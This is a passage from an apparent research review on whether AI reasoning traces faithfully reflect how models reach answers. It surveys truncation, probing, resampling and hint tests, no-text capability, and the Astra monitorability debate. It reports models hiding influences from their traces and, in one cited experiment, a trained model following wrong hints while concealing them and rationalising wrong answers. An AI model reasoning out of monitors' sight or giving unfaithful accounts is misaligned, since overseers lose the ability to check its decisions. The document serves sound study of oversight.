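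The theory behind the limit is fairly solid. Pan and colleagues cite a proof that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can't solve problems that need more sequential steps as the input grows, such as deciding whether two points in a network are connected. Brown-Cohen and colleagues add that, if widely believed conjectures hold, shallow circuits can't do a standard form of planning either.

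But a depth of several thousand lets a model do a lot of work without writing it down. It may be able to answer a question such as the perimeter of the triangle in a single pass, in which case the trace is optional. The argument applies only to questions too hard for the model to answer without text, a threshold that researchers can measure.

Even above that level, the argument guarantees only that *some* of the reasoning passes through the trace. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that a trace could contain harmless reasoning while the incriminating part stays in the activations. The argument also doesn't guarantee that the model uses words the way a reader understands them. Korbak and colleagues expect that it usually will, because it first learned to use words from human text, but they warn that heavy reinforcement learning could erode this.

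*State over Tokens* (2025) distinguishes more sharply between two roles of the reasoning tokens: carrying the state of a computation from one pass to the next, and being read as English. In the triangle trace, the next pass may need the 13 but not the surrounding words about Pythagoras. The key-value cache also preserves earlier results, so the paper isn't quite right to describe the passes as stateless apart from the tokens. But the cache can't return those results to lower layers, so long serial work still needs the tokens.

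Models can also do better after writing meaningless tokens. Barez and colleagues describe experiments by Pfau and colleagues in which models wrote filler, such as rows of dots, and then solved problems they had previously failed. The dots give the network more positions at which to compute in parallel, but they add no depth, and a fixed row of them can't store a partial result. So when a model improves after writing a reasoning trace, that is weak evidence that it used the meaning of the words.

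The argument from parallel work and the argument from serial depth are compatible. On a long problem, a trace can correctly record which result led to which and still omit how each pass produced its result. Barez and colleagues accept that a trace may be real computation on hard tasks and propose judging faithfulness task by task.

### Models that reason without writing

The serial-depth argument relies on the chosen token being the only way for information to return to the bottom of the stack. Two designs that weaken this argument have shaped much of the later work. The recurrent-depth model of Geiping and colleagues (2025) runs each token through the same layers several times before producing the next one. COCONUT, the continuous-thought model of Hao and colleagues (2024), feeds its final state back in as the next input instead of producing a token.

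The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka described the first of these in a September 2026 article. The model has 3.5 billion parameters and repeats a group of four layers between two fixed layers at the start and two at the end. Its operators can choose the number of loops. With 32 loops it has the equivalent of 132 layers, and with 64 it has 260. Beyond about eight loops, its results on a common-sense test barely improved, but its results in mathematics and programming kept improving. The model can still write a trace, but it can do more serial work between one word and the next.

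When a model reasons in continuous thoughts, its steps produce no words. The whole state, up to 65,536 bits, returns to the bottom of the stack at each step, compared with 17 bits in the earlier illustration. Opaque depth grows with every step. If the 40-layer transformer with a depth of 3,280 took 200 continuous steps, its depth would be 656,000. An assessor might still recover some of the reasoning, since Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that tools for translating internal states into likely tokens may work on continuous thoughts. But the assessor would have no written steps to edit, and the model could only report its reasoning in words afterwards.

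By 2026, looped models had moved beyond research prototypes. Nanbeige4.2-3B, an open model from July 2026, runs its 22 layers twice. ByteDance's Ouro runs 48 layers four times, for an effective depth of 192 layers. According to Raschka, a September 2026 study called SMELT estimated that looped models need 6.8% to 18% less training computation to reach the same quality. Another 2026 proposal, by Ramji and colleagues, adds symbols to the vocabulary that the model can reason in but that have no meaning in any human language.

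A looped model isn't always deeper than other models. Sheffield and colleagues point out that 60 layers run twice are about as deep as 120 ordinary layers, so the number of loops matters more than whether a model has any.

The full-bandwidth transformer feeds back the top-layer state together with the chosen token. Wang and colleagues write that this adds no serial depth in the long run, whereas Sheffield and colleagues list it among the most worrying designs. They disagree about what to count. An ordinary transformer that writes 200 tokens already runs 200 passes in sequence, and the feedback doesn't change that number. But a long chain of reasoning in an ordinary transformer has to go through the written words, and the feedback lets it bypass them entirely.

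The design adds less than 1% to the computation for each token, and Wang and colleagues were able to introduce it late in training, starting from an ordinary model. It is unclear whether the design makes traces less informative. Raschka notes that the tendency towards shorter traces disappeared after further training to follow instructions, and that the experiments didn't test faithfulness.

Depth figures also depend on a judgement about what people can read. DiffusionGemma, a Google model, drafts a stretch of text and revises it repeatedly instead of writing one token at a time. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) puts its opaque depth at 28.6 times that of the corresponding Gemma 4 model if the intermediate drafts don't count as readable, and at 1.1 times if they do. Sheffield and colleagues acknowledge a different flaw in their own measure, which gives the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4-Pro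 a high depth because of long chains of very small computations. They don't consider these chains a real concern.

The issue reached a wider public in September 2026, when *The Information* reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra used recurrent depth. Kahn (2026) presented this as fact in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?* Raschka thought it highly likely but stressed that OpenAI hadn't confirmed it, and Sheffield and colleagues still treated it as unconfirmed in November. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the depth of the company's frontier models, including Astra, was within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

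A factor of two is tiny compared with what continuous thoughts allow, but large for ordinary transformers, where Sheffield and colleagues equate a doubling with years of growth. They add that the models just before Astra may have been shallower than GPT-4, so the increase from those models could have been two- or threefold.

OpenAI's safety report found that Astra's traces reveal less about its behaviour than earlier models' traces did about theirs. Raschka attributes this mostly to shorter traces, which more capable models tend to write anyway. Sheffield and colleagues think greater depth may have contributed substantially. To separate these explanations, someone would have to compare models that differ in depth but not in capability, and no such comparison of Astra is public.

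*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki et al., November 2026) reported that some architectural changes improve reasoning without text, as does lower perplexity, meaning better prediction of text. An ordinary transformer could therefore learn to do more within the same number of layers, and it would need to write down its reasoning for fewer tasks.

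## Testing whether the written steps affect the answer

A reasoning trace is evidence of how a model reached its answer only if the answer depended on the trace. An assessor can check this by changing the trace and measuring how often the answer changes. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham et al., 2023) sets out the tests that most later work builds on.

### Four ways to disturb a trace

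An assessor could disturb the triangle trace, with its correct answer of 30 cm, in four ways.

| Test | Change to the trace | What it checks |
|---|---|---|
| Truncation | Stop after "25 + 144 = 169" and make the model answer at once | Whether the model needs the remaining steps |
| Mistake | Write "25 + 144 = 196" and let the model continue | Whether later steps use this number (if so, the answer becomes 31) |
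| Paraphrase | Reword every step but keep its meaning | Whether the exact wording carries information that a reader would miss |
| Filler | Replace the whole trace with a row of dots | Whether the model benefits from the extra forward passes alone |

For the truncation test, Lanham and colleagues cut each trace after every sentence in turn and compared the model's immediate answer with the one it gave after the full trace. They then plotted the share of matching answers against the fraction of the trace that the model had seen. The area over this curve (AOC) sums up how much the answers depended on the trace:

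$$\text{AOC} = 1 - \int_0^1 s(x)\,dx$$

where *s*(*x*) is the share of answers that match when the model sees a fraction *x* of the trace. If the model gives the same answers with or without the trace, the curve is flat at 100% and the area is zero.

In a hypothetical example, a model answers 100 algebra questions and 100 general-knowledge questions, writing a four-sentence trace for each.

| Sentences kept | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
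|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra, matching answers | 40% | 50% | 70% | 90% | 100% |
| General knowledge, matching answers | 94% | 96% | 98% | 100% | 100% |

With straight lines between the points, the area under the algebra curve is 0.70, so the area over it is 0.30. For general knowledge, the area over the curve is about 0.02. Some early answers match the final answer by luck, particularly on multiple-choice questions, so the area over the curve stays well below 1 even when the model relies heavily on its trace.

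Lanham and colleagues found a similar spread in a real model. Across eight sets of multiple-choice questions, the area ranged from 0.02 on easy school science to 0.44 on algebra word problems. The model's answers depended heavily on its traces for some sets and hardly at all for others, which an average over all eight would have hidden. Larger models also tended to depend less on their traces.

Paraphrasing the written steps made little difference to accuracy, which counts against the idea that their wording carried hidden information. Filler didn't improve accuracy, so the benefit of a real trace probably came from its content rather than from the extra passes.

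Dots did help the models in the experiments by Pfau and colleagues (2024), but those were small transformers trained for this purpose, and they learned to use the dots only with carefully chosen training examples. Lanham's model had no such training. Later models could acquire the ability in some other way, so an assessor should still repeat the test despite the negative result from 2023.

### Two ways to misread the result

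A model may use its written trace and still give the same answer after the assessor alters a line. If the model has a second route to the answer, blocking the first may change nothing. The model can also correct the error as it writes. After the assessor plants 196, the model may write that the sum should be 169 and carry on to 30. The answer is the same as before, but the model must have used the false line to correct it, so the assessor needs to read the continuation as well as the answer.

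In a truncation test, the model writes no further steps for a reader to examine. If it still answers 30 when the trace stops at 169, it was able to finish the problem internally. That doesn't prove that it did so the first time, when it could write the steps down.

A changed answer can also be misread, because the edited trace may be something the model would never write. A model that almost never gets 25 + 144 wrong has had little practice at handling an incorrect sum of 196 in its own working. A model that has learned to finish its reasoning before answering may guess badly when it is cut off, even if it could normally have solved the problem without a trace. In that case, the area over the curve overstates how much the model relies on its trace.

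Both problems arise from altering the text. An assessor can avoid them by leaving the trace unchanged and looking for the answer in the activations, or by having the model itself write alternative continuations.

### Finding when the model has the answer

Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, looked inside nine open models with 3 to 34 billion parameters as they worked on small arithmetic puzzles such as A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3, A = ?. Three examples in the prompt showed the model how to set out its work by copying the equations, finding that B is 5, substituting that value and concluding that A is 6.

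To find out when a model had worked out each number, they trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a value from the model's activations. They trained a separate probe for each variable at each layer and token position on 10,000 puzzles, then tested it on 2,000 puzzles that contained none of the same sums. If a model had solved the puzzle while reading it, some probe should have been able to detect the 6 before the trace began.

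None could do so reliably. Before the trace, the best probe for each model identified A in only 17.8% to 26.0% of puzzles. Every value was a single digit, so a random guess would be right about 10% of the time. During the trace, the figure rose to between 93.2% and 100%. Probes identified B more often before the trace, in 28.9% to 67.4% of puzzles. So a model had sometimes done the first sum in advance but had rarely done the second.

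A probe can find information that the model never uses, so Kudo and colleagues also copied activations from one puzzle into the model's run on another and checked whether the answer changed to match. Copying activations could change the final answer only when they came from the trace, not the question. Each step depended on the one before it, and the answer depended mainly on the last part of the trace. This is strong evidence that the written steps were part of the computation.

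The traces weren't always a full account, however. When Llama 3.2 3B, the smallest of the models, wrote a wrong value for B, a probe had often found the right value slightly earlier. The model had apparently computed the correct number and then written another, which nobody could have discovered from the text alone. Kudo and colleagues couldn't explain why this happened.

They call the traces faithful, which is a stronger claim than the experiment supports. The experiment shows that the answer formed during the trace, but not that the trace included everything that influenced the answer. The models were also following a format they had just been shown, on puzzles that a more capable model could probably solve in one pass. In such a model, the probes might well find A before the trace starts.

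Other research has found that some models settle on an answer early and keep writing. Boppana and colleagues (2026) call such reasoning "performative", according to *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026). This is compatible with the arithmetic results, because the same model can need its trace for a hard question but not for an easy one. What the model writes after settling on an answer is much like an after-the-fact explanation, so an assessor would be wrong to treat that part of the trace as a record of how the model decided.

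### Finding which steps matter

A trace may have hundreds of steps, and people who check one usually look for the few that determined the outcome. Du and colleagues tested whether those steps can be identified from the text.

They measured a step's importance by resampling. To assess one step, they cut the trace just before it, let the model finish 50 times, and counted how often it arrived at its original answer. Then they did the same with the step included. The difference between the two rates is the step's advantage:

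$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

Here *V*(*s*) is the probability of reaching the answer from the text so far, *s*, and *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the probability after adding the step *a*. The model writes every continuation itself, so it never has to respond to an edit it would not have made.

In one trace for a competition geometry problem, the model stopped twice to check its work, writing one sentence about a possible error in the problem setup and another about whether the error was in the coordinates of point A. The first sentence had no effect on the probability of reaching the final answer. The second uncovered a sign error and raised the probability from about 52% to about 94%, even though the two sentences look about equally important.

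In the main experiment, three small Qwen3 models each produced ten traces for each of 180 mathematics questions. Du and colleagues switched off the models' "thinking" mode, which produces much longer traces, for most of the experiment. They counted a step as consequential if they were at least 95% confident that it had changed the probability by more than ten percentage points. Few steps met this standard, but almost all traces for difficult competition problems contained at least one. A smaller share of the traces for easier questions did.

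Du and colleagues also measured how often each type of step was consequential. When the models answered correctly without thinking mode, expressions of doubt and self-checks were the most likely to be consequential, although the models wrote fewer of them than with thinking mode on. When they answered incorrectly, the statement of the final answer was the most likely to be consequential. Du and colleagues suggest that these models often made up a wrong answer at the very end. If so, checking the earlier steps in those cases wouldn't reveal the error.

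They then gave the traces to other language models and asked them to pick out the consequential steps. The more capable judges did better than a baseline that used only the frequency of such steps. But they fell well short of the best possible score, which was itself limited because importance was estimated from 50 resamples. Training a model specifically for the task helped a lot with traces that ended in a wrong answer and much less with those that ended in a right one. Because the judges were language models, the result doesn't directly cover human readers, but it matters for the many researchers who use such judges to analyse traces.

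Du and colleagues also draw a conclusion about when models solve problems that their method can't support. They measured the share of traces in which the correct answer was already the more likely outcome at the first step. For the smallest model, this share rose from 24% to 61% when they switched thinking mode on. Without thinking mode, it rose from 25% for the smallest model to 39% for the largest. They take this to mean that these models had effectively solved more of the problems before they began to respond.

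But the model could write out its reasoning again in each resample, so a high probability at the first step shows that it reliably reaches the answer by reasoning, not that it already has the answer. The models that Kudo and colleagues studied solved nearly all their puzzles, so they would also have shown a high probability at the first step, yet the probes couldn't find the answer until the trace was under way.

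The same problem affects individual steps. If a model always writes "25 + 144 = 169" when it solves the triangle question, cutting that line has no effect, because the model writes it again in every resample. The line's advantage is zero even if the answer depends on it. An assessor who wants to know what the answer depended on needs both resampling, which finds the points where the reasoning could have gone another way, and planted mistakes, which test whether the model uses a particular line.

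### How much a model can do without writing

A simpler experiment is to forbid the trace and find the hardest problems the model can still solve. Researchers usually express this no-text capability as the time a person would need for those problems. For example, a model with a 50% time horizon of ten minutes solves about half of the problems that take a person ten minutes.

Much of this no-text capability seems to come from pretraining, when a model learns to predict text. Perplexity measures this skill. A model with a perplexity of eight is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) adds to the evidence from Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI that low perplexity and no-text capability go together, and urges every leading AI company to publish its own figures.

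Lower perplexity generally comes with larger models and more training, so a correlation alone can't show which of the three produces no-text capability, the ability to solve problems without writing out the steps. This matters little for forecasting, because companies will keep trying to lower perplexity to improve their models, so no-text capability will probably keep rising. Pachocki and colleagues expect reasoning traces to become less useful for monitoring as models improve. They also warn that no-text capability is an imperfect proxy, since a model that could solve a problem without writing out its reasoning may still write it out and use it.

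OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made the largest jump on record in solving problems without written working. The Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 reports in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that Astra could solve, without written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit was about 6 minutes for the models previously tested by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation that tests frontier models before their release. AISI's report of 2 December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), concludes that many of the properties that make AI systems possible to oversee are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

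When OpenAI released Astra in September, AISI had put the figure at 30 minutes. According to the essay *Astra is hard to monitor*, the institute had little time for that first test and warned that the estimate might be too high because of contamination. Contamination means a model has seen test questions or their solutions during training, so it can answer from memory.

A separate estimate makes it less likely that contamination explains the whole jump. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* used a wider set of tasks, including logic puzzles and chains of look-ups in which each result determines where to look next. It put Astra's 50% time horizon between 8 minutes and an hour, and probably between 15 and 40 minutes. The range is wide because Astra solved nearly all of the tasks, leaving too few failures to locate its limit. Using data up to April 2026, the same group had earlier forecast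 a horizon of 7 minutes by 2028 and 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

These times measure how hard a problem is for people, not how much hidden computation a model performs. A student may spend 40 minutes searching for an approach that a model recognises at once. But Astra also did much better than earlier models on tasks that require sequential steps, so recognition can't fully explain its performance.

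Before relying on a trace, an assessor should therefore test whether the model can answer similar questions without writing anything. If it usually can, the trace may still be accurate, but the difficulty of the question is no evidence that it is. With a horizon of around half an hour, this would apply to most questions people ask in everyday work, if the mathematical results carry over to them.

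### The dispute over Astra's shorter traces

The day after Astra's release, *Astra kicks off AI monitoring debate* (Semafor, 2026) reported that the model appeared to write out less of its reasoning. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, said the model seemed able to solve hard competition mathematics without writing out any steps. The debate was sharper because the report that Astra used recurrent depth was only days old.

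Greenblatt and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had both signed the 2025 paper in which Korbak and colleagues argued for reading traces. Korbak and colleagues also asked developers to measure how well people can monitor their models and to publish the results. Constantin points out that under the European Union's code of practice for AI, developers file these results with the EU's AI Office.

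OpenAI's safety report said the traces had become less informative, and Pachocki described reading traces as a fragile method that was "unfortunately trending in a negative direction". But the company disputed the cause. Pachocki said the reasons didn't depend on changes in architecture. Tomek Korbak, the 2025 paper's first author, who was then at OpenAI, attributed the decline to a jump in intelligence. He said OpenAI had not changed the traces by rewarding or penalising what the model wrote in them.

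*Astra is hard to monitor* argues that greater intelligence can't explain all of the decline in monitorability. Its author would have expected a model as capable as Astra to have a no-text horizon of 5 to 9 minutes, based on the trend in earlier models, but AISI's first estimate was at least three times that. The author concludes that something else must have changed, possibly recurrent depth, while accepting that OpenAI uses only a little of it. The author would prefer that OpenAI had made a mistake, because that could be corrected, whereas if capability alone caused the decline, every better model would make it worse.

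Raschka, in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, thinks the alarm about shorter traces is overdone. Astra uses fewer tokens than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to reach the same accuracy. But Luna, a smaller model in the same family as Sol, needs 80% more tokens than Sol for similar results, and nobody considers Sol much less transparent than Luna for that reason. Better models make fewer mistakes and so backtrack less, which shortens their traces.

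Less backtracking is a good explanation of why traces get shorter, and it shows that length alone is a poor measure of how much a model leaves out. It doesn't explain the results without text, because a model that writes nothing has no written backtracking to cut. The rise from 6 minutes to 30 or 40 must therefore reflect more reasoning within the network, better recall or contamination.

OpenAI's own study in November gives each side some support. The link with perplexity fits the company's view that traces become less necessary as models improve, even without a new architecture. But the study also found that some architectural changes increase no-text capability, as the critics had feared. It doesn't show how much either factor contributed in Astra's case. The critics' best evidence is the gap between Astra and the earlier trend, but that trend is based on only a few models. One large deviation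 could mean that OpenAI changed something important or that the trend was never reliable.

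## Testing whether the report leaves out what decided the answer

Planting mistakes and resampling both start from steps the model wrote down, so they can't reveal a cause that the trace never mentions, such as the false total of 32 cm in the triangle example. To catch an omission like this, researchers need to know the cause in advance. The simplest way is to supply it themselves, as a hint in the question.

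### How the hint test works

Suppose a model answers a multiple-choice question with B. The researchers ask again in a new conversation, adding a line saying that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is C. If the model still answers B, or moves to A or D, they exclude the case. If it moves to C, they count the case as influenced and check whether the report acknowledges the professor. The verbalisation rate is the share of influenced cases in which it does.

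The test excludes cases where the model ignored the hint, because a report needn't mention something that didn't affect the answer. Most researchers also make the hint point to a wrong answer, because a model that moves from a wrong answer to the right one may just have reasoned better the second time.

Some answers would have changed anyway. Models usually pick their tokens with some randomness, and any added text can tip a close decision. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, whose 2025 study set the pattern for most later ones, estimated these accidental changes from the answers that moved to an option the hint did not recommend. Let *p* be the share of questions on which the answer moved to the hinted option, *q* the share on which it moved to some other option, and *n* the number of options. If accidental changes spread evenly over the options, the hinted one receives *q*/(*n* − 2)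 of them. The share of the moves that the hint really caused is then

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{q}{(n-2)\,p}$$

and the corrected verbalisation rate is the raw rate divided by α, with a ceiling of 100%.

Suppose a test uses 1,000 four-option questions, excluding any that the model already answered with the hinted option. With the hint, 200 answers move to the hinted option and 80 move to one of the two remaining options, so *p* is 0.20 and *q* is 0.08. About 40 answers would move to each option by chance, including the hinted one, so α is 1 − 0.04/0.20 = 0.8. If the reports mention the hint in 60 of the 200 cases, the raw rate is 30%. The corrected rate is 37.5%, or 60 of the 160 answers that the hint changed.

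The correction assumes that models never mention the hint when their answer changed by accident. If they sometimes do, the corrected rate is too high. The correction also underestimates how many changes were accidental when the hint points to the right answer, because a model that reconsiders a question it got wrong is more likely to choose the right option than another wrong one.

### What models acknowledge

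The method goes back to a 2023 study by Turpin and colleagues, which Barez and colleagues summarise. The researchers put worked examples in the prompt and reordered the answer options so that the correct one always had the same letter. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often picked that letter for the real question too. Accuracy fell by as much as 36%, and the explanations never mentioned the pattern.

Yanda Chen and colleagues applied the test to reasoning models, which write a long trace before answering. According to Anthropic's summary of the study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it used one, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%. For hints saying that the model had gained unauthorised access to the answer, the rates were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1. Traces that omitted the hints were longer on average than those that mentioned them, so the models weren't omitting hints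 to save space.

In another experiment, the researchers rewarded a model during training for choosing the wrong answers that the hints pointed to. It learned to do so in more than 99% of cases. In most of the test scenarios, the model mentioned the hint in its trace less than 2% of the time, and it often argued there that the wrong answer was correct. Anthropic cautions that the main test used multiple-choice questions too easy to require a trace, and that it might be harder for models to leave out their real reasoning on more difficult tasks.

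Reasoning models still mention cues much more often than other models do, according to *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025), by Chua and Evans. In the figures Barez and colleagues quote from it, R1 mentioned cues 59% of the time, compared with 7% for DeepSeek-V3, which doesn't reason at length.

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran a broader comparison of 12 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The models answered 498 questions from two standard tests of academic knowledge, with six types of hint. In 10,276 of the 41,832 runs, the hint influenced the answer and a judge, Claude Sonnet 4, could score the text. The judge found that the model acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size explained little of the difference.

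R1 scored 74.8% in this study, almost twice its score in Anthropic's. Young offers possible reasons: his hints were more explicit, the version of R1 may have changed, and his judge may have counted more responses as acknowledgements. One of his hints told the model outright to use the leaked information, which makes it harder to use the hint without mentioning it.

How often models acknowledged a hint also varied widely with the type of hint. They acknowledged a leaked grading key 77.7% of the time and unauthorised access to the answers 79.4% of the time. The rate was 53.9% for a professor's opinion and 35.5% for a claim that the model itself had given the same answer before.

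Whether a hint is helpful or harmful may matter even more. Cornish and Rogers (2025), in *Examining the Faithfulness of Deepseek R1's Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested R1 on 445 logic puzzles. The model acknowledged a strong harmful hint in 94.6% of cases but reported fewer than 2% of helpful ones. The helpful hints still affected R1, which rechecked its answers less often when it had one. The model may report harmful hints more often because, unlike helpful ones, they conflict with its own working, and it has to deal with that conflict in writing.

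If so, tests with wrong hints overstate how often models acknowledge influences in ordinary use. Most notes, documents and suggestions that people put into a prompt are at least roughly right, and a model could rely on them heavily without mentioning them.

### What reaches the final answer

These rates depend on which text the researchers read. Young searched the trace and the final answer separately for words such as "professor" and "grader". On average, in influenced cases, such words appeared in about 87.5% of traces and about 28.6% of answers. For OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B, they appeared in 93.0% of traces and no answers. The gap was smaller for R1, at 95.5% of traces and 72.5% of answers.

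Young suggests that models recognise the influence internally and systematically suppress it in their answers. The word search doesn't establish this, because a final answer usually leaves out most of what the trace contains. To show suppression, Young would have to find that answers omit the hint more often than they omit other equally important considerations. The search also counts the word "professor" even in a trace that dismisses the professor's opinion.

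A user who reads only the answer misses most of the acknowledgements. For example, the invoice assistant might write in its trace that it trusted a note in the supplier's email, but tell the clerk only that the total is correct.

### Asking the model to disclose hints

One remedy is to tell the model to report any hints. Mehta (2026), in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, tried this in a study of 9,154 trials with 11 models. Without special instructions, the models mentioned the hint in 20.7% of 1,908 trials. Telling them that researchers were monitoring their reasoning made no significant difference (21.8%), but telling them to look for hints and state what they found raised the figure to 100%.

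When Mehta gave the same instruction with questions that contained no hint, the models appeared to report a hint in 150 of 220 trials (68.2%). In a further experiment, the instruction lowered accuracy from 43.6% to 27.7% and raised the share of answers that followed the hint from 29.5% to 53.2%. Drawing a model's attention to a hint may therefore make the model more likely to follow it.

The rate of false reports is probably an overestimate. Mehta's program counted a response as an acknowledgement if it contained a word such as "hint", "tag" or "notice", so it would have counted a statement that the question contains no hints. The 100% figure has the same weakness, and Mehta accepts that nobody checked the program's labels by hand.

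The 20.7% includes trials in which the model ignored the hint, so it isn't a verbalisation rate either. In one such trial, a tag marked a wrong expansion of "GDP" as verified, and the model gave the right one without mentioning the tag. The tag didn't decide the answer, so a faithful report could leave it out, but Mehta treats the omission as a failure of transparency.

After each response, Mehta asked the model whether it had noticed any hints. It answered yes in 99.4% of the trials without special instructions, and he concludes from this that the models had deliberately left the hints out. These answers are weak evidence of what happened the first time. Mehta acknowledges that the question itself encourages a yes, and the hint was still in the conversation, so the model could reread it before replying.

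### Newer models and harder hints

In *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026) tested eleven models in October, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. They gave each model 60 graduate-level science questions that it could usually answer correctly, so it needed little help. A simple hint stated a wrong answer in a tag beside the question, while a complex hint required the model to calculate that answer, for example using modular arithmetic.

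All eleven models followed simple hints more often than chance would explain. To measure how much of this went unreported, the researchers took the share of questions on which the model followed the hint without mentioning it, and subtracted the share on which it chose the same option with no hint. The difference was 38 percentage points for GPT-5.5 and only 3 for GPT-OSS-120B. With 60 questions per model, a 3-point difference could be chance. GPT-5.5's 38 points is a large effect, although some of its omissions may come from the summary that outside researchers see instead of its trace.

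When the hint was complex, the rate at which most models followed it without mentioning it fell close to chance. Claude Opus 4.8 often followed complex hints but nearly always mentioned them. This fits the serial-depth argument that a model has to write down a calculation too long for a single pass. Dhoot and colleagues acknowledge another possible explanation, that some models may have failed to work out the complex hint or been less inclined to follow it once they had to reason about it openly.

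They also measured how well each model could work out a hint without writing out its reasoning. When the models had to answer at once, Claude Opus 4.8 lost at most 12 percentage points of accuracy on multiplying large numbers, while GPT-5.5 lost 44 to 56, so a hint that one model can only work out in writing may not require writing from another. Even when models could have worked out the hint without writing, they usually wrote about it. The researchers suspect that training encourages this habit and warn that further training could remove it.

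Dhoot and colleagues found that how often a model follows hints doesn't predict how often it mentions them. A verbalisation rate alone can therefore mislead someone who wants to know how many answers have an unreported cause. In an invented example, a model that follows 60% of hints and acknowledges 70% of those it follows leaves 18% of all its answers with an unreported cause. A model that follows 10% and acknowledges only 30% of those has a worse verbalisation rate, but leaves only 7% of its answers with an unreported cause.

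### Whether an omission makes a trace unfaithful

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) argues that the hint test wrongly counts incomplete traces as unfaithful. Any short account of a large computation has to leave things out, so a trace could describe much of the reasoning correctly without mentioning the hint.

They ran the hint test on three small open models, and in at least 80% of the influenced cases the trace didn't mention the hint. They then replaced those traces with three dots. In many settings the answer changed in more than 20% of cases, and in one setting it changed in 60%. Where the answer changed, the trace had affected it despite omitting the hint.

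They also separated two routes by which a hint can act. It can influence the answer directly, or it can change the trace, which then influences the answer. With *x* for the original question, *x*ₕ for the question with the hint, and *c* and *c*ₕ for the traces that the model writes in each case, the two effects are

$$\text{direct} = p(x_h, c) - p(x, c), \qquad \text{indirect} = p(x, c_h) - p(x, c)$$

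where *p* is the probability of the hinted answer, and the researchers average each effect over many questions. Suppose this probability is 10% with the original question and trace. It rises to 30% if the researchers add the hint but keep the old trace, and to 55% if they supply the new trace but leave out the hint. The direct effect is then 20 percentage points and the indirect effect 45. When the hint was a professor's opinion, Zaman and Srivastava found an indirect effect above zero for every small model and set of questions, even though the traces never mentioned the professor.

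This is good evidence that the traces helped produce the answers, but a trace can do that and still mislead. A model might respond to the professor's opinion by writing a one-sided argument for C, which might then make it more likely to answer C. The reader would see the argument but not why the model made it. Such a trace meets the criterion of causal relevance but not completeness.

A further experiment by Zaman and Srivastava is less convincing. They sampled 128 traces per question and estimated the chance that at least one of *k* traces would mention the hint. For Google's Gemma 3 4B and the professor hint, the estimate reached almost 90% with 16 traces. They take the rise as a sign that the model leaves the hint out for lack of room, but the chance of at least one mention rises with the number of traces whatever the reason for the omissions. If each trace had an independent 13% chance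 of mentioning the professor, 16 traces would contain at least one mention 89% of the time (1 − 0.87¹⁶).

They reply that random mentions would have produced a similar rise for every type of hint, but the other two types stayed almost flat in the small models. However, the line would also be flat if the chance of a mention were close to zero. A user also normally gets one trace rather than sixteen.

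Barez and colleagues accept that hint tests can overstate unfaithfulness, but answer that any notable amount of it is still dangerous. The two sides disagree more about the standard for faithfulness than about the experiments. Measuring the indirect effect can be more informative than the hint test for judging whether the written reasoning contributed to the answer. But a trace that omits the professor's opinion misleads a reader who wants to know whether that opinion swayed the answer, even if the omission came only from compression.

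### How the judge changes the score

Researchers also have to decide what counts as an acknowledgement. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, scored the same 10,276 cases in three ways. A search for set phrases found an acknowledgement in 74.4% of them. When a panel of three language models then examined the cases that the search had missed, the figure rose to 82.6%. Claude Sonnet 4, working alone, put it at 69.7%. (The phrase-search figure is uncertain, because Young's breakdown by type of hint implies about 82%.)

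| Hint | Phrase search plus panel | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Professor's opinion | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| Model's supposed earlier answer | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| Answer in metadata | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| Leaked grading key | 80.6% | 77.7% |
| Unauthorised access | 88.4% | 79.4% |

The gap is widest for the professor's opinion. The two methods gave the same verdict on 56.5% of those cases, which sounds moderate. But two judges who assigned their labels at random, at the same overall rates, would have agreed on 53.7%. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is therefore

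$$\kappa = \frac{0.565 - 0.537}{1 - 0.537} \approx 0.06$$

on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Nearly all the disagreements went the same way. In 883 cases only the search and panel found an acknowledgement, and in 2 cases only Claude did.

The phrase search counts any mention of the hint as an acknowledgement, while Young asked Claude whether the trace relied on the hint. Suppose a trace mentions that a professor favours C, then argues for C on other grounds. It would pass the search but not a strict judge. The strict judge is closer to the definition of faithfulness, because the researchers already know that the hint changed the answer, and this trace gives a different reason. But deciding what a trace relies on takes more interpretation than finding a phrase, and Young had no human labels to check either method against.

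The choice also changed the ranking of the 12 models. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first under the search and panel but seventh under Claude, while OLMo-3.1-32B rose from ninth to third.

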